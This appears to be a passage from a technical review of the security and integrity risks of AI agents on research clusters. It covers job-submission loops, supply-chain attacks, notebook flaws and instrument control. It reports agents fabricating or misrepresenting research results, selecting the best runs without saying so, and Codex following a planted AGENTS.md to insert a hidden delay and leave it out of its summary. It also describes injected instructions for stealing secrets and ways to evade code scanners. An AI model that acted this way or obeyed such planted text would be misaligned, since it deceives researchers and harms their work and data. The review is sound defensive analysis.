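A shell command runs immediately on the machine where the agent is working, whereas a job submitted to the scheduler may start on other machines hours after the session has ended. The job draws on the project's allocation and runs outside any sandbox the harness has placed around its own commands.

Resubmitting jobs is a normal use of agents. The handbook of Rashid Lab, a research group, says the biggest time-saver on a cluster is letting Claude manage the loop of submitting, monitoring and fixing jobs. Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* tells users not to let an agent submit jobs unattended, and warns that a loop resubmitting a failing GPU job can exhaust an allocation in hours. NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, also lists a runaway submission loop among the problems a person should catch before the command runs.

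In the Harvard data, when a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But 57% of the agent users whose jobs failed had at least one failure recur in the same form on a separate occasion, perhaps because a new session starts without the previous session's conversation.

Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people. Zheng and colleagues interpret most of these cancellations as trial and error, since a resubmission usually followed. Slurm lets users cancel any of their own jobs, so an agent cleaning up its test jobs could mistakenly stop a simulation that has been running for days and lose everything since the last saved checkpoint.

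A job that runs on 8 GPUs for 24 hours uses 192 GPU-hours, so 50 such runs could waste 9,600 GPU-hours. That is about 1.3% of the total used on Harvard's cluster during the study.

The calculation assumes that every run lasts the full 24 hours. If each crashed after ten minutes, all 50 would use about 67 GPU-hours, which most projects could absorb. Jobs waste far more when they run until their time limit and leave nothing usable, for instance because they hung or never saved their output. If the 50 jobs ran one after another, they would take 50 days, and somebody would probably notice. But if 400 GPUs were free, they could all run at once and finish in a day, which leaves much less time to notice.

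### Limits that would stop the loop

Slurm can cap usage in several ways, but some caps only slow the loss. *Resource Limits*, by Slurm's developer, SchedMD, describes the main caps, and the table applies them to the 50 runs.

| Slurm limit | What it caps | Effect on 50 runs of 8 GPUs for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GrpTRESMins | Total processor or GPU minutes over time | Stops the loop when usage reaches the cap |
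| MaxWall | Running time of each job | Blocks 24-hour jobs if the cap is shorter, but allows any number of short ones |
| MaxSubmitJobs | Jobs waiting or running at one time | Rejects a bulk submission, but allows one job after another |
| MaxJobs | Jobs running at one time | Makes the remaining jobs wait |
| GrpTRES | Processors or GPUs in use at one time | At 8 GPUs, spreads the runs over at least 50 days |

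Only GrpTRESMins limits total GPU time. Suppose a site sets it to 300,000 GPU-minutes (5,000 GPU-hours) and the jobs run one after another. The first 26 jobs use 4,992 GPU-hours. Slurm would then start the 27th and kill it an hour later, when usage reached the cap. With the "safe" option enabled, Slurm would not start the 27th job, because it could not finish within the cap.

A cap equal to the project's whole allocation would still let one agent use all of it, so a smaller cap on the individual user or on a class of jobs is more useful. Depending on the site's settings, recorded usage can also decrease over time, which gradually allows more jobs. SchedMD notes that a limit on one model of GPU does not apply to a job that requests a GPU without specifying a model. None of these limits exists until the site configures it, and NERSC, Purdue and other centres each make their own choices, so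 a researcher has to find out which apply.

Researchers can reduce the potential waste themselves by requesting a short time limit for test jobs. A one-hour limit would reduce the computing time used by the 50 runs from 9,600 GPU-hours to 400. Time limits occasionally fail. Mahidol University's *Common Warnings* describes a March 2026 incident, which did not involve an agent, in which a user's background session survived the end of a 30-minute job. Slurm could not kill the session's processes because they were waiting on network storage, so it took the machine out of service for everyone.

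Some agent systems for clusters run their own check of the requested time and remaining credit before submitting a job. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) objects that these systems do not monitor the job once the scheduler has accepted it. A job with a reasonable request can still waste every hour it was granted, and only Slurm's limits or a person looking at the output will end it.

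### Damage to scientific results

An agent can also do harm by getting a failed job to finish. If the failed simulation ran out of memory, the agent could request more memory, or it could make the simulation's grid coarser so that the job fits, which would alter the scientific results. Loosening a convergence tolerance or dropping the rows that cause an error would have a similar effect. The scheduler records a completed job in every case, and the researcher may see only that the job finished.

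Failed runs that go unreported can also distort a result. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) gives the example of a study that plans 24 runs, of which 20 succeed. A report based on those 20 may look consistent, but if the four failures were the runs at the highest temperatures, the average describes a narrower range of conditions than the researcher intended.

Checking the finished output may not reveal such changes. Waks and Glocker planted faults in eight small study packages and asked 18 model reviewers to look for them. Nearly all the reviewers noticed contradictions, such as a broad claim based on narrow evidence. Only one noticed that a required measurement was missing, and only two noticed that the package did not state how the data had been split. The reviewers had not seen the approved plan, so they had little way of knowing what should have been there.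 The test used the researchers' own examples and did not measure how often agents introduce these faults.

Other work does show agents misreporting research. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested AI research systems under pressure to complete tasks and found fabricated or misrepresented results in 34.2% of 231 runs. The benchmark was designed to provoke misconduct, so this figure does not estimate the rate in an ordinary laboratory. The paper also cites earlier analyses of logs that showed agents generating artificial data after their code failed and reporting the analysis as a success. In a case study described in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the case study's author removed the selection that fell outside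 the task.

Unintentional errors can be just as hard to detect. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested a research agent called CMBAgent on 18 astrophysics tasks. On the computing tasks, its main failure was code that ran without errors but produced believable, wrong numbers. On the research problems, it often reported physically inconsistent results without a warning. The study's simplest comparison system used GPT-4o-mini, a small and outdated model, and current agents may do better. The results are still useful evidence that a job finishing without errors is a poor test of whether its answer is correct.

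Less evidence exists on whether an attacker could cause such changes on a cluster. Li plans for the TaskBound benchmark to include silent changes to parameters, filters and provenance (the record of which code, settings and data produced a result), but reports no measurements. Zheng and colleagues found that agents leave little provenance because they act directly through the shell and the scheduler, where nothing prompts them to note why they changed something. A later reader may be unable to tell which run produced a published figure and which were abandoned attempts.

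Waks and Glocker propose fixing the data, the measurements and a list of expected runs in a plan before the work starts, then comparing the plan with what ran. An agent could still revise its methods, but it would have to declare the revision. The comparison works only if the agent cannot edit the approved plan or the record of what ran. On a cluster, that generally means keeping both where the researcher's own account cannot write.

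## Software packages and agent extensions

When an agent installs software from the shell, code that neither the researcher nor the model wrote can run under the researcher's account. Zheng and colleagues found that agents on Harvard's cluster issued more package and environment commands per user than people did. Some agents also used the `--trusted-host` option to turn off certificate checks in pip, Python's package installer.

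### From a name to running code

Suppose the failed simulation stopped because a Python library was missing. The agent reads the error and decides which package would provide the library. A library's import name often differs from its package name (code that imports `cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`), so the agent may have to get the package name from memory or a search.

The installer looks up the package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and works out which other packages it needs and which versions are compatible, a step called dependency resolution. One request can bring in dozens of packages that nobody asked for by name. Unless the researcher has fixed the versions, the installer usually takes the newest compatible ones. It then downloads the packages, builds any that arrive as source code, and copies the results into the researcher's software environment, where the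 simulation can import them.

The point at which a package's own code can first run depends on how the software is distributed.

| Source of the software | What arrives | Earliest point at which its code can run |
|---|---|---|
| pip, source distribution | Source code with build instructions | Dependency resolution, because pip may have to run the build code to learn what the package needs |
| pip, wheel | Prebuilt files | First import, or the next start of Python if the wheel contains a `.pth` file |
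| conda | Prebuilt files, sometimes with scripts | Installation, if the package has a post-link script; otherwise activation of the environment or first import |
| npm (JavaScript) | Code, sometimes with install scripts | Installation, if npm's settings allow the scripts |
| Cargo (Rust) | Source code | Compilation, if the package has a build script |
| Site software module | Software that the centre's staff installed | When the user loads the module or starts the program |

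Even `pip download`, which fetches a package without installing it, can run a source distribution's build code, so an agent that downloads a package to inspect it may run that code before reading it.

Wheels are safer to install than source distributions because pip only unpacks them. But a wheel can include a `.pth` file, which Python reads every time it starts. Python executes any line in it that begins with `import`, even if no program uses the package. Research groups often share one environment in a project directory. If one member's agent installed a package with a malicious `.pth` file there, the code would run under each colleague's account whenever they used that environment's Python, whether interactively or in a job.

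### Wrong and invented names

Attackers publish malicious packages under names that resemble genuine ones or sound useful, so that people will install them. The TrapDoor campaign began on 22 May 2026. The Hacker News (2026), drawing on findings by the security company Socket, reports that it involved more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions across npm, PyPI and the Rust registry Crates.io. The packages stole SSH keys, cloud credentials, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets.

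TrapDoor used three of the routes in the table. According to Notebookcheck, the JavaScript packages ran their harmful code through install scripts, the Rust packages through build scripts, and the Python packages on import. The Python packages fetched that code from a website controlled by the attackers, who could change it without releasing a new version. The theft did not depend on an agent and would have affected anyone who installed one of the packages by hand.

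Agents played a larger part in PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs describes in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026). The attackers published bait packages that offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware themselves. Each listed many popular dependencies and a few malicious ones. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and made it a dependency of the bait. Pezo counts 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months. A reviewer who checked only the package the agent had named would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful code was in its dependencies.

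On 28 February 2026, a commit (a recorded code change) that listed Claude Opus as co-author added one of the bait packages to a cryptocurrency trading program. The co-author line shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether the model or the human developer proposed the package. In January, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had reported using the same package because it had a function the bot needed.

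Pezo argues that the attackers wrote their boastful README files for agents to find, and that the packages fooled agents more often than people. Two cases are weak evidence for that comparison, and ReversingLabs sells package scanning. The explanation is still plausible, because an attacker can test a README on the model the victims use and rewrite it until the model recommends the package, but cannot test it on the human victims beforehand. PromptMink would have harmed the user whether a person or an agent installed it.

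A model can also recommend a package that does not exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, installing the package runs the attacker's code. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples generated with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers ran a sample of prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten reruns, so an attacker could collect such names in advance.

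Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the rates can't be applied to a 2026 agent. The study counted names in generated code, but an agent also runs the install command. If the name is unregistered, the agent gets an error and can search for the right package. An invented name therefore does harm only if an attacker has registered it first, so a useful rate for current agents would measure how often they complete installs of such packages. TrapDoor and PromptMink, the two big naming campaigns described here, did not rely on invented names. Attackers may find it easier to publish something an agent will find in a search than to guess which names it will invent.

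### Hijacked releases of genuine packages

Checking a package's name doesn't help when the genuine package is malicious. In 2026, attackers twice compromised releases of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface. Users install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

Attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI on 24 March, after obtaining credentials through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs at the time took the newest version. Many of the downloads probably came from automated builds, so the number of people affected was likely far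 smaller than the download count.

According to LiteLLM, both compromised versions had malicious code in the library's server component, and one also had a `.pth` file that ran whenever Python started. PyPI says less exactly that the malware ran on install. Users who had pinned an earlier version (told the installer to accept only that one) were not affected, nor were users of the official Docker container image, which pins its dependencies.

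FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes an attack on a developer who had not asked for LiteLLM. The Cursor editor automatically started an old MCP server on the developer's laptop using uvx, a tool that downloads a Python program with its dependencies and runs it in one step. The server depended on LiteLLM without a fixed version, so uvx fetched the malicious version six minutes after it was uploaded, according to FutureSearch's (2026) timeline. No model chose the package, and the attack did not involve prompt injection.

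The developer noticed the malware only because it had a bug. Every Python process it started triggered the `.pth` file again, until about 11,000 processes froze the laptop. On a login node, the same bug could disrupt everyone's work unless the site limits processes per user. When the developer asked Claude Code to investigate, it first attributed the suspicious commands to its own normal activity, then found the package after further questions.

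The second compromise, on 21 October, began with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May and had not revoked. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the key gave access to a platform where LiteLLM ran its own agents. The platform held a GitHub token so that agents could propose code changes, but the token carried the full rights of the organisation's owner. The attackers used the token to take over the release process and publish version 1.107.0, which PyPI quarantined about an hour and 45 minutes later.

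LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid. The attackers also replaced several official Docker images, including the one labelled "latest", so switching to the official image could have exposed users in October, although it had protected them in March.

Smaller packages face the same danger. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that attackers hijacked Microsoft's agent-framework package on 17 November 2026. The malicious releases stole credentials every time Python started and stayed available for roughly 45 minutes. At the package's usual rate of 190,000 downloads a month, that would be about 200 downloads. In May, a malicious release of Mistral AI's Python package ran its code only when the package was imported, so installing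 it without importing it did not trigger the payload.

None of these hijacks required the victim to use an agent. But an agent may increase a researcher's exposure, because an agent that rebuilds environments day and night is more likely to install a package during a two-hour hijack than a person who installs new software once a month.

### Packages that plant instructions for agents

A package can also leave instructions for the agent. Many harnesses read a project file (AGENTS.md for Codex, CLAUDE.md for Claude Code) that tells the agent how to work there. The harness presents the contents as the project owner's rules, so the model gives them more weight than it would give an ordinary file.

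TrapDoor's attackers stole credentials directly and also planted such files. According to Bitcoinist (2026), Socket found hidden text instructing Claude and Cursor to run what looked like a routine security scan but would find secrets on the machine and send them out. This part of the campaign could work only through an agent. Neither Bitcoinist nor Notebookcheck reports how many agents complied, so it is unknown how much damage this added to the direct theft.

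NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a controlled demonstration in which the company's security researchers wrote a malicious Go library and made a small program depend on it. They then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When the library's code ran, it checked whether it was inside a Codex environment and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for the agent to insert a five-minute delay into the program and not to mention it.

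Codex followed the instructions in the file. It also added a comment asking any AI that summarised the change to leave out the delay, and the summary of the proposed change omitted it. The researchers had switched off the agent's internet access, but this did not stop the attack because it did not need to send any data out.

NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. Code that can write to AGENTS.md can also edit the program itself or, outside a sandbox, steal a key, so the attacker gains no new permissions.

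OpenAI's reply is correct about access rights, but the planted file can make the attack last longer and be harder to notice. The library's code may run once, in an environment with no network access or credentials, while the file can influence an agent that later has both. Uninstalling the library does not delete the file. The harmful edit also appears within a change the researcher requested, so it looks like the agent's own work. In a shared project directory, a malicious package installed by one researcher could influence the agents of several colleagues who never installed it. In a simulation, an unexplained delay would waste computing allocation, and a small parameter change could be even harder to notice.

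### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

Researchers add extensions to their agents much as they add packages to Python. A skill is an installable set of instructions, often with scripts, for a kind of task such as preparing Slurm jobs. A plugin typically bundles skills with other extensions. MCP servers are also extensions, as are hooks, which are scripts the harness runs at a set point, for example to check a command before it executes.

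Zheng and colleagues found that 16.3% of agent users on Harvard's cluster ran some extension: 8.7% had skills or plugins installed, 3.2% ran an MCP server and 2.4% ran their own hook scripts. Skills, plugins and MCP servers matter most here, because researchers who write their own hooks are not relying on a stranger's code. Zheng and colleagues point out that third-party extensions act with the user's identity on the cluster and can submit jobs and write to group directories, but do not report finding a malicious one.

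TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on a campaign of malicious skills that the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. After people had installed them, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and configuration files and send them out.

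One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though that is not a count of people, and some installs may predate the malicious change. Zenity could not say how many users the attackers had harmed. It also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty names that it believes attackers had reserved for later. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified, but anyone who had already installed one still has to delete it.

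A skill can do harm even if it contains no code, because the agent can turn a plain sentence into a command. A scanner that looks for malicious code may therefore miss such a skill. Unlike most software packages, most skills are short enough for a person to read in full, but the skills.sh campaign shows that one reading is not enough. Copying a reviewed skill into the project's own Git repository prevents silent updates and makes later edits visible.

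MCP servers are programs with dependencies, so they need the same care as any other package. FutureSearch responded to its incident by moving its server to a remote machine, where a compromised dependency cannot access the user's files. However, whoever runs the remote machine can read whatever the agent sends it, so a local server with fixed dependency versions may be better for confidential research data.

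### Defences and what they cost

Each of the usual defences protects against only some of these failures. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in an environment, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a file changes. A release delay makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. A vetted mirror is a private copy of a registry, limited to approved packages.

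| Defence | Look-alike name | Invented name | Hijacked release | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | No help when someone first adds the package | No help when someone first adds the package | Keeps out a bad release newer than the lockfile | Keeps the package's text the same, good or bad |
| Three-day release delay | Helps if the registry removes the package in time | Helps only against recent registrations | Would have kept out the LiteLLM and agent-framework releases | Helps if the registry removes the package in time |
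| Vetted mirror | Strong, if staff approve each name | Strong, because the install fails | Helps if staff hold back new versions | Helps only if reviewers read the text |
| No install scripts or source builds | Postpones the code until import | Postpones the code until import | No help against code in a `.pth` file or an import | Stops an install script from writing the file |
| Installing before the agent starts | Lets a person check the name | Keeps the agent from installing its own invention | Little help | Little help, because the agent reads the text later |

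Release delays have the best recent record against hijacks. The March LiteLLM release was available for under three hours by either account, and the October release and the agent-framework release for less than that. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, says delays are probably the best current defence. Delays depend on other people finding the malware first. Notebookcheck reports that Socket's median detection time for TrapDoor was five minutes and 27 seconds, but detection by one company does not remove a package from the registry. A three-day delay would not have fully protected users from PromptMink, whose malicious packages came and went for months, because it would have let older ones through.

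PyPI recommends setting the delay once for the whole account, so that it applies to every install. This suits agents, which may omit an option that has to be added each time. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and a single command-line option overrides it. For a researcher, the most likely annoyance is being unable to install a bug fix that a colleague released yesterday. The delay does not cover code installed directly from a Git repository, which is how a lot of research software is installed.

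A lockfile protects an established project well and helps others reproduce its results. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not make a proper lockfile, because it records versions without hashes. According to Willison, PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. This reduces one risk for people who pin only versions, because an attacker can no longer add a malicious file to an old, trusted version. However, a hash shows only that a file is unchanged. A lockfile created during the October incident would have recorded the malicious LiteLLM, and the hash of a TrapDoor package would not have changed when the attackers altered the code it fetched.

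Maintaining a lockfile takes some work when the software is unusual. Adding one package can change the versions of many others, and environments that mix conda and pip may need two lockfiles. Packages compiled on the cluster also depend on its compilers and libraries, which a Python lockfile does not record.

Refusing install scripts and source builds causes more problems for researchers than for most programmers. Many specialised packages have no wheel, and a simulation code often has to be compiled against the cluster's own version of MPI, the library that lets processes on different nodes communicate. Researchers can allow source builds for those packages alone, preferably in a sandbox that holds no credentials. The restriction is still useful for all other packages, but it would not have stopped LiteLLM's `.pth` file or TrapDoor's Python packages.

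A vetted mirror gives the strongest protection against wrong package names, but it is also the most restrictive option. Someone has to review each package, so a researcher may wait days for an obscure analysis tool. Site software modules have the same drawback. For many fields, conda-forge is a reasonable compromise because volunteers review a new package's build recipe before accepting it. This makes it harder for an attacker to register an invented name, but it doesn't guarantee that later releases are safe.

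The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, suggests installing dependencies before starting the agent, or checking during and after the session what it has installed. It also advises against using the newest package versions and recommends reviewing the actions an agent takes after reading installed skills. Reviewing installations afterwards is the weaker choice because malicious code can steal credentials in seconds. If dependencies are installed first, the agent will sometimes stop to ask for a missing library, which may be tiresome for a researcher exploring unfamiliar code. Installing first works best if the agent cannot write to the finished environment, since it could otherwise install the missing library itself.

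Planted instructions need a separate check because they can be present even when the package list is clean. NVIDIA recommends limiting who can write to files such as AGENTS.md and setting alerts for unexpected changes. A simple version is to keep the project's rule files in Git and, after each installation, look for new or altered ones before the agent starts its next session.

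## Notebooks and live code sessions

Many researchers analyse data in notebooks, which combine code, text and results on one page. The program behind a notebook can stay running for days and keep data in memory, whereas a script run from the shell frees its memory when it finishes. An agent connected to the notebook's program can use whatever the researcher has already loaded.

### The parts of a Jupyter system

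Jupyter, the most common notebook system, has four parts. The document is a JSON text file that stores the cells (blocks of code or prose) and the output of earlier runs. The browser page displays the document and lets the user edit it. The kernel is a separate process that runs the code, usually in Python, R or Julia. The server connects the page to the kernel, saves files, and usually provides a file browser and a terminal.

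When a researcher runs a cell, the page sends the cell's code through the server to the kernel, which returns the output for display. On a cluster, the page is typically on the researcher's laptop, while the server and kernel run on a login or compute node. An agent can edit the document like any other file or send code to the live kernel, generally through an MCP server.

### What stays in a running kernel

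Suppose the researcher investigates the failed simulation in a notebook. One cell loads the output files, and another asks for a password and opens a connection to the group's database. Even if the researcher deletes both cells, the data and the open connection remain in the kernel, and any later cell can use them. An agent that runs a later cell could therefore query the database without seeing the password.

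In a Python notebook, a line in a cell that begins with `!` runs as a shell command, so an agent with only a notebook tool can do nearly everything that an agent with a shell can. A sandbox around the harness's own commands generally does not cover a kernel that the researcher started.

Leftover variables can also corrupt results. An agent might drop some rows from a table to test an idea, and every later cell that uses the table would then work on the reduced data. The notebook may not reveal this, because it shows the cells in the order they were written, and the kernel may have run them in a different order. Restarting the kernel and running every cell from the top exposes the problem, though it doesn't undo changes to files or cancel submitted jobs. Giving the agent a separate kernel with only the data the task needs avoids most of these problems, but large datasets must then be loaded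 twice.

Sites have trouble seeing what happens in a kernel. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (Cao, 2024) notes that Jupyter's encrypted messages are hard for network monitors to inspect, and that its logs mostly track usability and performance. Harvard's process monitoring has a similar gap because Python code in a cell usually doesn't start a new process.

### Content that the agent reads or runs

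A notebook file contains more than the page displays. An agent that opens the raw file may read any metadata, attachments and saved output in it, and an attacker could plant instructions in any of these. Saved output is especially suspect because the notebook's author can edit it by hand, so it may not match what the code produces.

Running a stranger's notebook cells is as risky as running a stranger's script. Flaws in Jupyter's export tool, nbconvert, also put people who ran no cells at risk. When a user on Windows exported a notebook containing SVG graphics to PDF, nbconvert searched for an external drawing program in places that included the current folder. An attacker who had placed a malicious program there under the expected name could run code with the user's permissions. Reading every cell would not have revealed the attack, because the malicious program was a separate file.

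The security company Imperva reported this flaw in June 2025 and published it that December, before a fix was available. Security Boulevard republished Imperva's account as *Code Execution in Jupyter Notebook Exports*. The account is now out of date about the fix, since MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-53000*, lists a patch in version 7.17.0.

That version is still unsafe for notebooks from strangers. According to the vulnerability tracker for the Linux distribution NixOS, a notebook with crafted attachment names could make nbconvert write files outside the output folder, and the attacker could choose their location and file type. An attacker could use this to plant project rules that an agent would later load. nbconvert 7.17.1 fixes the problem.

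Jupyter Server had a related flaw in the web view of an exported notebook. A script hidden in saved output ran with the same privileges as Jupyter's own pages, according to *PYSEC-2026-366*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV. If a logged-in user opened that view, the script could steal the login token and run code in the kernel.

Attackers can exploit all of these flaws without an agent, but an agent asked to convert a downloaded notebook to PDF would probably run the export without anyone checking the folder first.

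### A server that others can reach

By default, a Jupyter server listens on 127.0.0.1, so it accepts connections only from its own machine, and it requires a random token. A user or an agent can change both settings. If the server listens on 0.0.0.0 instead, it accepts connections on all the machine's network interfaces.

Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent asked to "serve the results" may launch Jupyter on 0.0.0.0. This may let the researcher open the page from a laptop, but it also opens the server to other people. They present this as a possibility and do not count cases. One policy violation they observed on Harvard's cluster was a server that exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password, but they do not say whether that server was Jupyter.

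| Server setting | Who can use it on a laptop | Who can use it on a login node |
|---|---|---|
| Local only, token required | Someone on the laptop who has the token | Someone logged in to the node who has the token |
| Local only, no token | Any program on the laptop | Anyone logged in to the node |
| All interfaces, token required | Anyone on a connected network who has the token | Anyone the site's firewall lets through who has the token |
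| All interfaces, no token | Anyone on a connected network | Anyone the site's firewall lets through |

A stranger who gets into a Jupyter server can use the terminal, files and kernel with the researcher's permissions. All users of a login node share its local address, so that address gives little protection on its own and the token matters more than on a laptop. An SSH tunnel is a safer way to view the results. It forwards a port on the laptop to the local-only server through the researcher's existing SSH connection. Many centres also run Jupyter portals with a normal login.

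Zheng and colleagues suggest that sites could require approval before a server listens beyond its own machine, block such servers by default, or control them through site policy. They consider complete isolation impractical because agents often need the network to fetch data.

A token protects only the parts of a server that check it. marimo, another notebook program for Python, had a terminal connection that skipped the login check, so anyone who could reach the terminal could run commands even if the owner had set a token. OSV's *CVE-2026-39987* notes that marimo's other connections checked logins correctly. marimo's *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* confirms that the flaw affected default installations and tells anyone with a publicly exposed deployment to upgrade. On 23 April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the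 flaw as exploited and set a 7 May deadline for dealing with it, according to GCVE (2026). The attack did not need an agent, but an agent could have exposed the server by starting marimo on all network interfaces.

Closing an exposed server may not end an intrusion. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40934* (2026) describes a flaw in Jupyter Server up to version 2.17.0 that kept old login sessions valid after the user changed the password and restarted the server. An intruder who had copied a session cookie could return once the server was reachable again. Version 2.18.0 fixes the flaw.

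### The connection between agent and notebook

In July 2026, Pluto Security, which sells monitoring for AI tools, reported two flaws in jupyter-mcp-server, a Datalayer program that lets an agent read, edit and run a live notebook. The program has been downloaded more than 400,000 times. Its main address required a token, but the addresses for switching notebooks and disconnecting did not. An attacker who could reach them could silently connect the agent to a notebook on the attacker's server.

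Pluto demonstrated two consequences with Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort. In one, Claude read a confidential customer list and then saved a summary, as asked, but the attacker had switched the connection, so the summary went into the attacker's notebook. In the other, the attacker swapped in a copy of the notebook with one figure changed. After Claude read the false figure, the attacker restored the original connection, and Claude wrote the false figure into the real notebook. In a laboratory, the altered figure could be a calibration constant.

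A more careful model would probably not have helped, because the attack used no planted instructions and the server gave the model no sign that the notebook had changed.

The second flaw let an attacker reach those addresses from a web page. In DNS rebinding, a malicious site first points its domain name to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's own machine, so the browser sends the page's requests to a program running locally. Servers can block this by checking which site a request came from, but the two unprotected addresses also skipped this check. Together, the flaws meant a malicious page could hijack a visitor's notebook connection. On a login node, the missing token alone might be enough for an attack, since other users are already on the machine.

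Both flaws affect the server only when it runs as a separate HTTP service. An MCP server can instead use stdio, exchanging messages directly with the harness that started it. The standard Python toolkit for MCP servers had a similar rebinding flaw, and GitLab lists servers using stdio as unaffected by it. Newer versions of the toolkit protect against rebinding, but according to Pluto this protection does not cover addresses that a developer adds separately, as Datalayer had. Pluto reports demonstrations but no attacks on real users.

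SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7810* (2026) describes similar problems in another, smaller notebook project, python-notebook-mcp, which accepted unauthenticated requests and let them reach files outside the notebook folder.

The table gives the fixes for the main flaws. The marimo versions come from the maintainers' notice, and MITRE's record of the PDF flaw cites the maintainers' advisory. The jupyter-mcp-server versions come from Pluto, which also lists the two advisories published for the flaws on 11 and 12 July.

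| Flaw | Class | Affected versions | Fixed in | Does the attack need an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF export, CVE-2025-53000 | Unsafe search for an outside program | nbconvert up to 7.16.6, on Windows | 7.17.0 | No |
| Export of attachments | Writing outside the intended folder | nbconvert 6.5 to 7.17.0 | 7.17.1 | No |
| Web view of an exported notebook | Script injection | Jupyter Server before 2.20.0 | 2.20.0 | No |
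| marimo terminal, CVE-2026-39987 | Missing authentication | marimo up to 0.22.5 | 0.23.0 | No |
| Switching notebooks, CVE-2026-77318 | Missing authentication | jupyter-mcp-server before 1.0.3 | 1.0.3 | Yes, one that is using the connection |
| Requests from web pages, CVE-2026-77359 | Missing origin check | jupyter-mcp-server before 1.0.3 | 1.0.3 | Yes, one that is using the connection |

### InstrMCP and laboratory instruments

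In some laboratories, a notebook controls physical equipment, so a wrong command can damage a sample or an instrument. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes InstrMCP, an MCP server that connects coding agents to instruments through a notebook the researcher shares. InstrMCP offers three privilege levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | When a person has to approve |
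|---|---|---|
| Safe | Read instrument settings, stored measurements and the notebook | Never, because the agent can only read |
| Unsafe | Also add, change, delete and run cells, including code that sets instruments | Before each of these operations |
| Dangerous | Everything the unsafe level allows | Never, because the software approves every request |

Cai and colleagues intend the dangerous level for simulations and for experiments with a well-known safe operating range. At the unsafe level, the consent request appears in the notebook interface. One approval can cover many instrument settings because the person approves the whole cell. An example cell in the paper sweeps a magnet from −9 to 9 tesla in 200 steps.

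At every level, a scanner checks the agent's code before it runs. One part looks for shell escapes and Jupyter's special commands. Another parses the Python code to find calls that run text as code, start other programs or alter the environment.

Cai and colleagues treat the scanner as only one layer of defence because it recognises patterns, and programmers can write the same operation in many ways in Python. For example, code can import a module indirectly or assemble a forbidden name from pieces while it runs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could get past the scanner and that nobody has tested it against one. They rely on the operating system and containers for stronger isolation.

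The scanner also looks for dangerous programming patterns, so it may miss a command that applies too high a voltage using ordinary Python. Laboratory configuration files for InstrMCP can address this risk more directly by setting limits on instrument values. Those limits may be less secure against hostile code, which runs in the same kernel as the instrument software and might be able to change them.

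An agent using InstrMCP can also define new tools while it works, subject to the same consent and scanning. Each tool can use the libraries and instrument connections in the live kernel. InstrMCP saves these tools to disk and reloads them when the server restarts, so a tool that a researcher approved in a hurry may still be available weeks later.

InstrMCP also includes advice for the agent in its results, such as a suggestion to wait until a sweep finishes. A rule against following anything in tool output would keep the agent from acting on this advice.

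Cai and colleagues tested ten combinations of model, harness and settings on 37 tasks reconstructed from real condensed-matter experiments, in 1,850 runs. The agents met 70 to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28 to 46% of those for analysing them. Errors in operating instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the criteria the agents missed.

These results do not show whether the safeguards work. Every run used the dangerous level, so no person reviewed a request, and the instruments were simulated, so no command could damage them. The low rate of operating errors is encouraging, but an error that loses a few points in a simulation could destroy a sample on real equipment. Cai and colleagues exclude high-risk operations such as changing a cryostat's temperature, which they say would need safety interlocks as well as a consent request.

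## Passwords, keys and access tokens

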